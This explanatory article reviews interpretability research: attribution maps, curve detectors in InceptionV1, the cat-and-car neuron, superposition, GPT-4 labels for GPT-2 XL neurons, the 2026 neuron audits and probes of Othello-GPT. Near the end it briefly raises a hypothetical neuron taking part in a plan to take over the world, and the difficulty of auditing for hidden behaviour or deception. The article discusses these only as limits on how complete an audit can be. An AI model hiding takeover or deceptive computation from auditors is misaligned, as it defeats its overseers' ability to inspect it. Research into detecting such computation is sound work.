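*Signal or noise?* compared attribution maps for electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The maps came from networks that had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. All the networks performed well, but the correlation between their maps was only about 0.52. It was 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where only a few parts of the recording should matter.

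Each map might still be right about its own network. Two networks can rely on different parts of a recording that contain the same information, just as two models can rely on different thermometers. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every input in order, not that scores add up. A faithful ranking has to differ between the two thermometer models, so it can't be stable. The researchers verified the core proof with proof-checking software. Neighbouring pixels are usually very similar, so heat maps probably have this problem too. Averaging the maps of many networks would make them more stable, but the average would no longer describe any one network.

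### Where, but not what

Even a correct heat map shows only locations. *Signal or noise?* gives the example of a map that highlights the T-wave, a bump that follows the main spike of each heartbeat. The network might have used the bump's height, its shape, or the time from the spike to the bump's end. These are different features, but the map would highlight the same part of the recording for all three.

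A heat map may highlight parts of the input that don't contain the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists the gradient, SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that give importance to suppressors, which are inputs that a model uses only to remove noise from other inputs. For example, a brain-recording model may use one channel only to subtract the heartbeat.

Some features, such as symmetry, have no location. In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler asked whether a skin-lesion classifier uses the lesion's symmetry. No single pixel is symmetric, and covering part of a lesion changes its area, average colour and border length as well as its symmetry. So they measured each lesion's symmetry and tested whether it was statistically related to the classifier's output among lesions with the same diagnosis. Without that restriction,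 any property typical of a disease would be related to the prediction, even if the classifier didn't use it.

Reimers and colleagues first tried the method on a tiny network that could detect only one of seven patterns. All seven patterns predicted the output almost perfectly, because they always appeared together. When the researchers compared only images of the same class, only the pattern in the network's filter still had a significant relationship with the output. In the skin-lesion classifier, they found that symmetry was relevant for identifying seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, but not for identifying melanoma. A heat map could highlight the whole lesion in both cases. The result is not conclusive, since another property that varies with symmetry among lesions of the same type could produce the same relationship. Like a probe, the method also works only for features that somebody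 has thought to measure.

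## The neurons of an image classifier, and the cat-and-car neuron

Researchers can study a network by picking a single neuron and finding out which pictures activate it, whereas a heat map starts from the pixels of one picture. They have done this most thoroughly for InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, about a hundred of which are dog breeds.

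The network is convolutional, so each of its neurons has an activation at every position in the picture. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes how the early neurons progress from raw pixels to object boundaries and simple shapes such as curves and triangles, and then to eyes and very small heads.

### Finding what activates a neuron

Feature visualisation produces a picture that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. It starts from random noise and uses backpropagation to find out how the activation would change with each pixel. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. The result is approximately the picture x that maximises

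a(x) − R(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation and R(x) is a penalty for unnatural pictures, without which the result tends to look like static. The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues use the same kind of gradient, but they leave the picture alone.

Everything in the finished picture is there because it raised the activation or because the penalty did not remove it, so the method gives causal evidence. But the picture is also an extreme case. For the toy neuron max(0, age − 0.5 × pulse), the input that maximizes the activation is an extremely old patient with no pulse. No such patient exists, but the input correctly shows that age raises the activation and pulse lowers it.

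Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, instead compared neurons with a fixed list of labels. They assembled about 60,000 pictures with labelled regions for roughly 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. For each neuron, they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and then scored the overlap with each concept over all the pictures:

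overlap = area in both the active and the labelled regions ÷ area in either

If the active regions cover 100 pixels, dogs cover 150, and 50 pixels belong to both, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. A neuron counted as a detector of its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is low enough that, when dogs cover the same total area as the active regions, a neuron can count as a dog detector with only 8% of its active area on dogs.

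The method also can't find a concept that is missing from the list. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes InceptionV1 neurons that are active where one side of a region has fine detail and the other is smooth. These neurons probably help find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. They make sense once explained, but Olah and colleagues had not expected them and were confused by them at first.

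### Curve detectors

The best-studied neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves. Each is most active for curves at one orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels, and others in the same layer respond to other orientations. *Curve Detectors*, by Nick Cammarata and others, includes detailed tests of one of these neurons, number 379 in layer 3b.

Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers made several pictures at once and added a term that rewarded differences between them. If the neuron had responded equally to another kind of picture, that term should have made it appear among the results.

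The researchers then looked at ordinary photographs. The neuron is active in only 11% of them, and usually weakly. Many of the pictures that activate it most are of clocks, so someone who looked only at the most activating pictures could have labelled it a clock detector. To find out which part of a picture was responsible, the researchers multiplied each activation in the layer below by its weight, which gives its exact contribution to the neuron's value before the ReLU. The contributions came from the curved edges.

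Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves at the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong orientation, and pictures without a curve. The groups separated well by activation, and strong activations nearly always meant a curve. Weak activations were less clear-cut. They were also much more common, so most of the pictures labelled as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers therefore gave no precision-recall curve, saying that labelling errors would dominate the recall. When they weighted each activation by how much it added to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

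Some of the remaining pictures contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and the article suggests that the neuron is better than people at detecting them. That may be true, but the researchers found those curves by examining what had activated the neuron, so they relied partly on the neuron's response to judge whether its label was right.

Drawn curves avoid this problem, because the researcher knows exactly what is in the picture. The best ones raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness hardly mattered, and sharp angles activated it less than smooth arcs did. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one curve detector, its activation gradually fell and that of the next detector in the family rose. But some barely visible changes to a drawn curve moved the activation by several standard deviations, which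 the researchers acknowledge is a sign of fragility.

The weights provide separate evidence. Olah and colleagues examined how the curve detectors connect to smaller curve detectors in an earlier layer. Each connection is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position. When two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights between them lie along a curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the arc. When the orientations are opposite, the weights are negative. In the next layer, neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detectors' output as one would expect.

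Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a small network by hand, using only their account of the algorithm. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that these artificial neurons and the natural ones respond to drawn curves in roughly the same way across a range of radii and orientations. This match is unusually strong evidence for their account, since a wrong one would probably not have produced a working copy. Even so, Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights in the natural neurons.

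Similar detectors appear in at least three other image networks, AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet. Olah and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but it gives some support for stability. Some orientations have no detector of their own among the neurons in layer 3b. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found additional curve detectors that fill such gaps. These were directions rather than single neurons, so a researcher studying neurons one at a time would have missed them.

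### Tests of the methods

Few neurons have received this much attention. Most neurons' labels are based on some visualisations and a set of pictures that activate the neuron most strongly, and several groups have tested how reliable that evidence is.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, deleted neurons from image classifiers and measured the loss of accuracy. They wanted to know whether neurons that respond mainly to one class, such as a "cat neuron", matter more than neurons with no obvious meaning. Their measure of this was

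selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that responds to only one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0. Selectivity turned out to be a poor guide to importance, and deleting the cat neurons did no more damage than deleting the confusing ones.

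This counts against the idea that a network relies mostly on the neurons that people find easiest to name. But the test measured overall accuracy, which can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points if the deleted neuron matters for only one class in a thousand. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured each class separately and found that deleting one neuron could seriously reduce accuracy on particular classes. A neuron's selectivity predicted that loss well. Selectivity is also a narrow measure of meaning, because a curve detector is easy to label but responds to curves in pictures of many classes.

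Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that feature visualisation can mislead. They modified trained classifiers so that the visualisations showed pictures the researchers had chosen, while the networks still classified photographs almost as before. One way to do this is to add a circuit that distinguishes optimised pictures from photographs and changes the neuron's response only to the optimised pictures. Nobody tampered with InceptionV1 like this, but the group found that ordinary networks also process visualisations very differently from photographs. They also proved that feature visualisation can guarantee predictions about a neuron's responses only for a very restricted class of functions. This objection weakens the case for the curve detectors less than for most neurons, because much of the evidence for them comes from photographs, drawings and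 weights.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether feature visualisations help people predict what activates a neuron. Participants saw reference pictures for an InceptionV1 neuron, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with visualisations as references and 92% with natural photographs, where guessing would give 50%. So the visualisations were informative, but the photographs that activated the neuron most worked better. The task was fairly easy, because one of the two new photographs activated the neuron very strongly and the other very weakly.

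A harder task gave much lower scores. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues covered different parts of a photograph and asked participants which version would activate a neuron more. Participants got 60% right with no reference images, and about two-thirds right with either visualisations or natural photographs. Most people who could recognise what activates a neuron still struggled to predict the effect of a change. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the easier kind of task to compare nine networks. From well over 100,000 responses, they found that none of the newer networks had neurons easier to understand than InceptionV1's.

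### Neuron 4e:55

Some neurons respond most strongly to pictures that don't seem to belong together. Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues used it in 2020 as their example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. They denied that it responds to something cats and cars have in common. Its visualisations contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which they took to be three separate things.

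A neuron can respond to different-looking pictures without being polysemantic. Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to dog heads facing either left or right. The network detects the two orientations separately in earlier layers and then combines them, and "dog head" is a good label for the result. People regard the two kinds of dog head as related, whereas Olah and colleagues saw no such relationship between a cat's face and a car.

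Polysemantic neurons make it much harder to explain a network from its weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Olah and colleagues based their explanation of why training produces such neurons on a car detector elsewhere in the network. This neuron, in layer 4c, responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car detector and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so it can't have mixed them because it couldn't tell them apart. Olah and colleagues proposed that mixing them saves neurons. They called this superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

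### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must store three features, "cat", "car" and "boat". Two directions can be at right angles in a plane, but three cannot. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart, for example:

cat = (0.87, 0.5), car = (−0.87, 0.5), boat = (0, −1)

Each feature's direction also gives the weights for reading that feature out. For a picture of a cat, the readout for "cat" is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, after rounding.

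| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout for cat | Readout for car | Readout for boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Neuron 2 responds equally to cats and cars, so anyone who studied only that neuron would call it polysemantic. The full layer's activations still distinguish the two. When only one feature is present, its readout is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. But when a cat and a car appear together, each readout is only 0.5, and when all three features are present, they cancel out.

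Superposition works well if the features are rare. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, the average squared error with the ReLU, summed over the three features, is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. A layer that gave each of two features its own neuron and ignored the third would have an error of p. When p is 0.1, the errors are 0.0165 and 0.1, so superposition has about a sixth of the error. Ignoring the third feature is better once p is above roughly 0.46.

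Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether training finds such arrangements in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of artificial features through a narrower layer and then reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, W contains the direction of each one, and b is a constant for each output. One experiment used two neurons and five features of varying importance. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, such networks stored only as many features as they had neurons.

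The pentagon has a bigger drawback than the triangle. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023), an introduction for lay readers, warns that two concepts active together may look like a third. If the two are not neighbours on the pentagon, the absent feature between them reads 0.62, while the two active features read only 0.19 each.

These experiments prove that superposition can arise in training and explain when it helps the network. They don't show that superposition is why any particular neuron in InceptionV1 responds to more than one thing, because Elhage and colleagues chose the features and made them independent. In photographs, a cat's face and a car might instead share a neuron because they look alike in some way.

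### The V-shape interpretation

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he rejects the interpretation of neuron 4e:55 that he helped write in 2020. In the central passage, quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he describes looking again at the grid of cat and car pictures, trying to think of one thing they could all be, and deciding that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". A cat's face narrows to a point at the chin, and a car seen at an angle comes to a point at the front.

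Further examples come from press reports. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and reports that rounded shapes have the opposite effect on the neuron. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

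Of these examples, the pool table, the flames and the train are the best evidence, because they are neither cats nor cars and the 2020 interpretation gives no reason to expect a response. A fox's face is weaker evidence, since it has fur, whiskers and pointed ears like a cat's. The dobermann and the snail's shell don't help settle the question, because a neuron for cats and cars shouldn't respond to them either. Examples picked to illustrate an idea also don't show how often the idea fails, which is the problem that made clocks misleading for the curve detector.

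Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity has a similar explanation, which he calls recursive generalisation. In his account, a neuron begins with one feature and branches out to related ones during training, so things share a neuron because the network treats them as similar. Under superposition, by contrast, things would share a neuron because they rarely occur together, whether or not they are similar. In the extracts that thezvi quotes, Cammarata claims that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons for a pose or shape that cars, dogs and other objects share. He adds that a neuron may look polysemantic because of poor tools, poor explanations or poor training, and he still includes superposition as a possible cause.

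Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that 4e:55 does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature. If this second-hand report is right, the revised claim is more modest, and the two interpretations differ mainly over why these things activate the same neuron, since they overlap on much of what activates it. The essay also covers audits of language models, and other researchers dispute its broader conclusions. Van Rooyen (2026), in *AI's black box may not be so black after all*, reports that South African experts regard the findings as unverified.

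### What would decide between them

The tests that worked for curve detectors would also work here. The most useful pictures are those for which the two interpretations predict different responses:

| Picture | If the feature is a V shape | If cats and cars merely share the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A plain drawn V | Strong | Weak |
| A cat's face edited to be round | Weak | Strong |
| A flat-fronted car seen head-on | Weak | Strong |
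| A pointed object with no fur, face or headlights | Strong | Weak |

A researcher could vary the angle of a drawn V gradually, as *Curve Detectors* did with orientation and radius, and compare the neuron's responses with its response to a real cat. If a drawn V produced a tenth of the response to a cat's face, the V shape would be part of the explanation, but the label "V-shape detector" would leave out most of what activates the neuron. The cat legs from the 2020 description also need testing, because furry legs are not obviously V-shaped.

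Sampling photographs at every level of activation would show how common the exceptions are. Someone who can't see the activations should record whether each photograph contains a V shape, a cat or a car. If the V shape is the feature shared by cats and cars, it should predict the activation even in photographs with neither, and also knowing that a photograph contains a cat should improve the prediction only a little.

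The weights could explain how the responses arise. If 4e:55 gets its input mainly from neurons for slanted edges and corners, that would support the V-shape interpretation. The 2020 interpretation would be more plausible if 4e:55 instead combines separate detectors for whiskers, fur and headlights. Under superposition, later layers should combine 4e:55 with other neurons to recover "cat" and "car" separately, as in the two-neuron example. But a network that used a general V-shape detector would also have to combine it with other evidence, so this test would be less conclusive than the drawings.

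Retraining InceptionV1 from different random weights might help show why cats and car fronts share a neuron. If the reason is their shape, they should often share one again, whereas if the pairing is arbitrary, cats should share neurons with different things from run to run. But superposition works best for things that rarely appear in the same picture, which would favour some of the same pairs every time, whatever their shape.

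None of these experiments would settle whether superposition is common. The car feature spread over dog neurons is a separate case, and Gorton found that sparse autoencoders could split some polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1's early layers into more specific features. Recursive generalisation is also hard to test as a general theory. Cammarata's example is a language model neuron that responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the string "iy". If a chain of such steps counts as a relationship, almost any two things could be related. Testing the theory would require specifying which relationships count before looking at a neuron's top pictures, then checking whether things that share a neuron are more similar than things chosen at random.

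## Automatic labels for every neuron in a language model

Sorting 800 pictures by hand is practical for one curve detector, but not for every neuron in a language model. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons in 48 layers of 6,400. In May 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4, a far more capable language model, to write a label for each one. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) credits Nick Cammarata with the initial idea and William Saunders with the first version of the scoring method.

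### Explain, simulate, compare

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neuron has an activation at every token. The method has three steps for each neuron:

1. The researchers collect the passages that activate the neuron most. They give GPT-4 the tokens with their activations, and GPT-4 writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. The Decoder gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
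2. GPT-4 receives the label and some text, but not the activations. It predicts how active the neuron would be at each token if the label were right.
3. A program compares the predicted activations with the real ones and gives the label a score.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) uses "explainer" for the model that writes the label and "subject" for the model under study. The second step makes the label testable, because a description that sounds good but predicts nothing gets a low score.

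The score is essentially a correlation:

score = Σ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[ Σ (aₜ − ā)² × Σ (sₜ − s̄)² ]

Here aₜ is the real activation at token t, sₜ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and a score near 0 means that the label is no help in predicting the activations. Take an invented neuron with the label "films" and test it on six words:

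| Word | Real activation | Activation predicted from the label |
|---|---|---|
| film | 10 | 10 |
| actor | 8 | 8 |
| scene | 6 | 6 |
| bread | 6 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 0 |
| tax | 0 | 0 |

The label scores 0.85, even though the neuron responds to "bread" as strongly as to "scene" and the label doesn't cover "bread". Without "bread" in the test, the score would have been a perfect 1. So a label can score high while missing a second meaning, and how much the omission lowers the score depends on the text the researchers choose for the test.

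### What the 2023 labels achieved

OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the project that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had a label that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI takes such a score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour on the text that activates it most. Hindustan Times reports that the 2023 project interpreted 1.7% of the neurons. That would be about 5,200 neurons, so this figure was presumably based on a cut-off lower than 0.8.

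A score may be low because the label is wrong, because GPT-4 simulated a good label badly, or because the neuron has no short description. The labels were at least partly at fault, since people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. The average score also rose with the capability of the model writing the labels. Asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, then having it revise the label after seeing how the neuron responded to them, also helped. The method worked less well on larger subject models, and OpenAI suggests that their later layers may be harder to explain.

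Most of the neurons with good labels were not very interesting. If a neuron responds only to particular words, a table of its usual activation for each word describes it just as well as a sentence does. Dan Mossing, a member of the team, used simple baselines of this kind to look for neurons that did something less trivial, and found some that respond to similes. A list of words would describe those neurons poorly, since a simile can contain almost any words.

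The labels also describe only what activates a neuron, not its effect on later layers. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The neuron would get the same label and the same score in either case, because both depend only on the text that activates it.

### Why the top examples mislead

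GPT-4 wrote its labels from the passages that activate a neuron most, and these passages can be misleading even when they all agree. Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to "film" and "actor", and less strongly to "bread". An explainer given only the strongest examples would label it "films". If the passages came from a collection of recipes, "bread" would be at the top of the list, and "baking" would seem an equally convincing label.

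Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in the BERT study, where people's descriptions of a direction changed with the collection of text. Each description may have been accurate for its own collection, but it would be a mistake to treat any of them as the direction's meaning in all text. OpenAI similarly warns that even a high-scoring label from its own method could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because the label only describes a correlation.

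Labels can also be too broad. Leo Gao, another member of the OpenAI team, was the first to notice that GPT-4's often were. Top examples make this error more likely too, because they show only cases where the neuron activates. If the invented neuron ignores "concert", for instance, GPT-4 could still label it "entertainment" because the top examples wouldn't show the exception.

Huang and colleagues use precision and recall scores, which can separate these two errors. For the six words, the label "films" has 100% precision, because the neuron is active on all three words that fit. Its recall is 75%, because only three of the four active words fit. If we change the label to "entertainment" and add "concert" to the test, the precision also drops to 75%. A correlation combines the two errors in one number, so it is hard to know how to fix the label.

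Huang and colleagues applied this test to GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They also ran the causal test, which replaces a neuron's activation with its value from a different input. Even the labels GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates and little or no causal effect. The causal result is weaker evidence against the labels, because a model could store the year, say, in dozens of neurons at once, and replacing one of them would then change little even if its label were perfect. That wouldn't explain the high error rates, though, because they depend only on whether each label correctly describes the inputs that activate its neuron.

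### The 2026 audits

Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL in the October 2026 essay that reinterprets neuron 4e:55, the supposed cat-and-car neuron. He used current AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons and now estimates that about 70% of them have just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. If his judgements are right, a sample of that size puts the true share within about four percentage points of his estimate.

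Cammarata's figures are higher for Qwen3-32B, a newer open model from Alibaba. In passages that thezvi quotes, he estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of the model's "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He also reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. According to Hindustan Times, however, it is too early to tell whether the approach will scale to the millions of neurons in the most advanced models.

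A "pole" is most likely one side of a neuron's range. A ReLU neuron has only one side because its activation can't fall below zero. GPT-2 XL uses a smoother version of ReLU that hardly goes below zero either. In Qwen3-32B and many other recent models, an activation is the product of two numbers that the neuron computes from its inputs, and it can be positive or negative. If the numbers are 3 and −2, the activation is −6, which pushes the later layers in the opposite direction from an activation of 6, so the two sides can do different jobs. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection of experiments on single neurons, tests each neuron twice, once by pushing its activation up and once by pushing it down.

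If that is what Cammarata means, it matters that he is counting poles rather than neurons. A neuron that responds to legal Latin at its positive pole and to football at its negative pole would count as two successes, although most researchers would call it polysemantic. Even if a neuron passes whenever each of its poles responds mainly to one thing, a 90% success rate for poles could mean that as few as 80% of neurons pass, because each failed pole might be in a different neuron.

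The headline figures therefore count different things:

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was counted | Neurons | Neurons | Neuron poles |
| What counted as success | The project managed to interpret the neuron | One main meaning | One main job |
| Share | 1.7% | About 70% | Roughly 90% |

thezvi makes the same objection, that the change from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The two GPT-2 XL figures are closer, since the model is the same, but they still answer different questions. A neuron can have one main meaning and still have had a bad label in 2023. Part of the increase is probably real, because OpenAI had already found that better explainers write better labels. To measure that part, someone could take the same 500 neurons and put the new labels through the 2023 scoring. At the old rate, eight or nine of the 500 would pass.

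### What counts as one main job

Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) reports that Cammarata has left the details of the language-model experiments to a technical companion paper. IBTimes UK notes that he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Other researchers can't repeat the count until he explains how he decided that a pole has one main job, and much of the disagreement is about that decision.

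Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata would describe a neuron's two or three meanings as a group, because he thinks the network treats them as similar. The two researchers could therefore agree on everything that activates a neuron and still disagree about whether it is polysemantic.

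The word "main" is also imprecise. The best-studied curve detector in InceptionV1 surely has one main job, but clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of its weighted activation. A neuron could pass Cammarata's audit with a similar share of its activity unexplained, so an audit that reported the share explained for each neuron would be much more informative than a yes or no.

Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on the work, unintentionally shows how easy it is to find a common theme. It describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things, all of which Italy produces. But Italy has a large economy, and a list of German or Japanese products would overlap heavily with this one. To support the label, the neuron would have to respond to Italian products that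 weren't on the original list and ignore shotguns made elsewhere.

Some of Cammarata's labels are specific enough that a test like this could prove them wrong. He writes that one neuron tracks the feeling of being in the right when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. A researcher could write stories in which the bargain breaks, or the expensive product works better, and see whether the neuron's activation falls. Labels this narrow would be impressive if they held up. He says that neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common he has found.

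Cammarata's best example is a neuron in a frontier language model that was mostly active on "pr". It also responded to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into what looks like random letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also produced "pr". Decoding gives the same answer whatever the researcher hopes to find, so this is better evidence than a theme thought up after looking at the examples. A comparison with addresses that did not activate the neuron is still needed, because words such as "product" and "privacy" are common in web addresses.

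### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalisation. In his example, a neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". The first step is easy because the neuron is already active on the "iy" in "diy". The second depends on meaning rather than spelling, so someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would find no connection.

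Hyperdimensional compares this to archaeology, with layers of meaning that build up over time. Developers often save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a researcher could test the idea by measuring the neuron's response to each string in every copy. If Cammarata is right, the responses should appear in the order "iy", "diy", "do it yourself". If "do it yourself" came first, or the neuron picked up some unrelated phrase at the same time, that would count against him. Superposition, in which unrelated features share the same neurons, does not imply any particular order.

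The test would have to cover many randomly chosen neurons, since a single chain in the right order could be luck. Almost any two things are related somehow, so it would also help if the researcher wrote down the expected chain from the early copies, before knowing where the neuron ended up, and then checked it against the later copies.

### What the labels leave out

If Cammarata's percentages are right, the 2 to 4% of poles he does not understand would number 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with a million neurons and two poles each. Nobody knows whether these poles matter, and an auditor looking for hidden behaviour has reason to worry about the parts that are hard to explain.

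Nanda's objection about coverage applies even to neurons with good labels. He points out that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but it is hard to guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, which is too many to check one by one, and most computations involve far more than two neurons.

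Cammarata's essay contains a partial answer. He compares a network to a jigsaw or a crossword, where understanding one piece limits what the neighbouring pieces can be. He also expects neurons in bigger models to be narrower and so easier to recognise. He therefore thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than looking for one vague concept, such as deception, among neurons that nobody has identified. But filled-in answers in a crossword help only if they are right. If AI tools write all the labels from the same kind of top examples, they may repeat the same kind of mistake, and the wrong labels could then appear to confirm one another.

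Cammarata used to think of neurons as nouns, such as a car or a curve, but now sees them as control flow, letting some signals through and keeping others out. If he is right, a label that only describes the text that activates a neuron is incomplete even when it is accurate, for the same reason that the label "full stops" was. An audit would have to involve changing the neurons as well as observing them.

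Experiments on every neuron in a model are now feasible. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in one language model up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. About 4% of the 884,736 replies described someone or something other than an AI. Single neurons can evidently have large effects when pushed hard enough, but such a push may take the model well outside its normal range. We also can't check a label about, say, bargains by asking the model who it is.

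A different line of work supports studying neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the entries of a sparse autoencoder. They used this to trace how a model computes its outputs in terms of its own neurons, without first training a second network. A short list of neurons is much easier to examine than a long one, so the finding removes one reason for giving up on neurons, although it does not show that each neuron on the list has only one meaning.

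## Searching for a known concept: the board inside Othello-GPT

A researcher using a probe starts from a concept, such as "this square holds a black disc", and looks for it in the activations, whereas automatic labelling starts from a neuron and looks for a description. Probing avoids the temptation to invent a name that fits a few top examples, but the researcher has to guess which concepts the network uses. That guess can matter a lot, as research on a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello shows.

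### How a linear probe works

A linear probe takes a layer's activation vector x and computes

p = softmax(Wx)

W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer. Each row is a direction, and multiplying it by x gives a score for that answer. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the answers are "empty", "black" and "white", scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

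To train the probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs with known answers and saves the activations. Training adjusts W to give the correct answers higher probabilities, but doesn't change the network. The researcher then tests the probe on inputs that were not in its training data.

A nonlinear probe adds a small hidden layer of its own:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

It can recognise more complicated patterns, but it can also do more of the work itself.

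### A network that saw only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who placed it isn't enough to determine its current colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network used for most language models, to predict the next legal move in Othello from the moves so far. The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers with 512 activations each and treats each of the 60 squares where a player can move as a separate word. Nothing in its input indicated that the squares form a board or that the discs have colours.

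The researchers trained one version of Othello-GPT on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The second version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they trained another copy on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves. On games it had never seen, this copy made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time.

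They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers.

| Probe | Untrained network | Network trained on random legal games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

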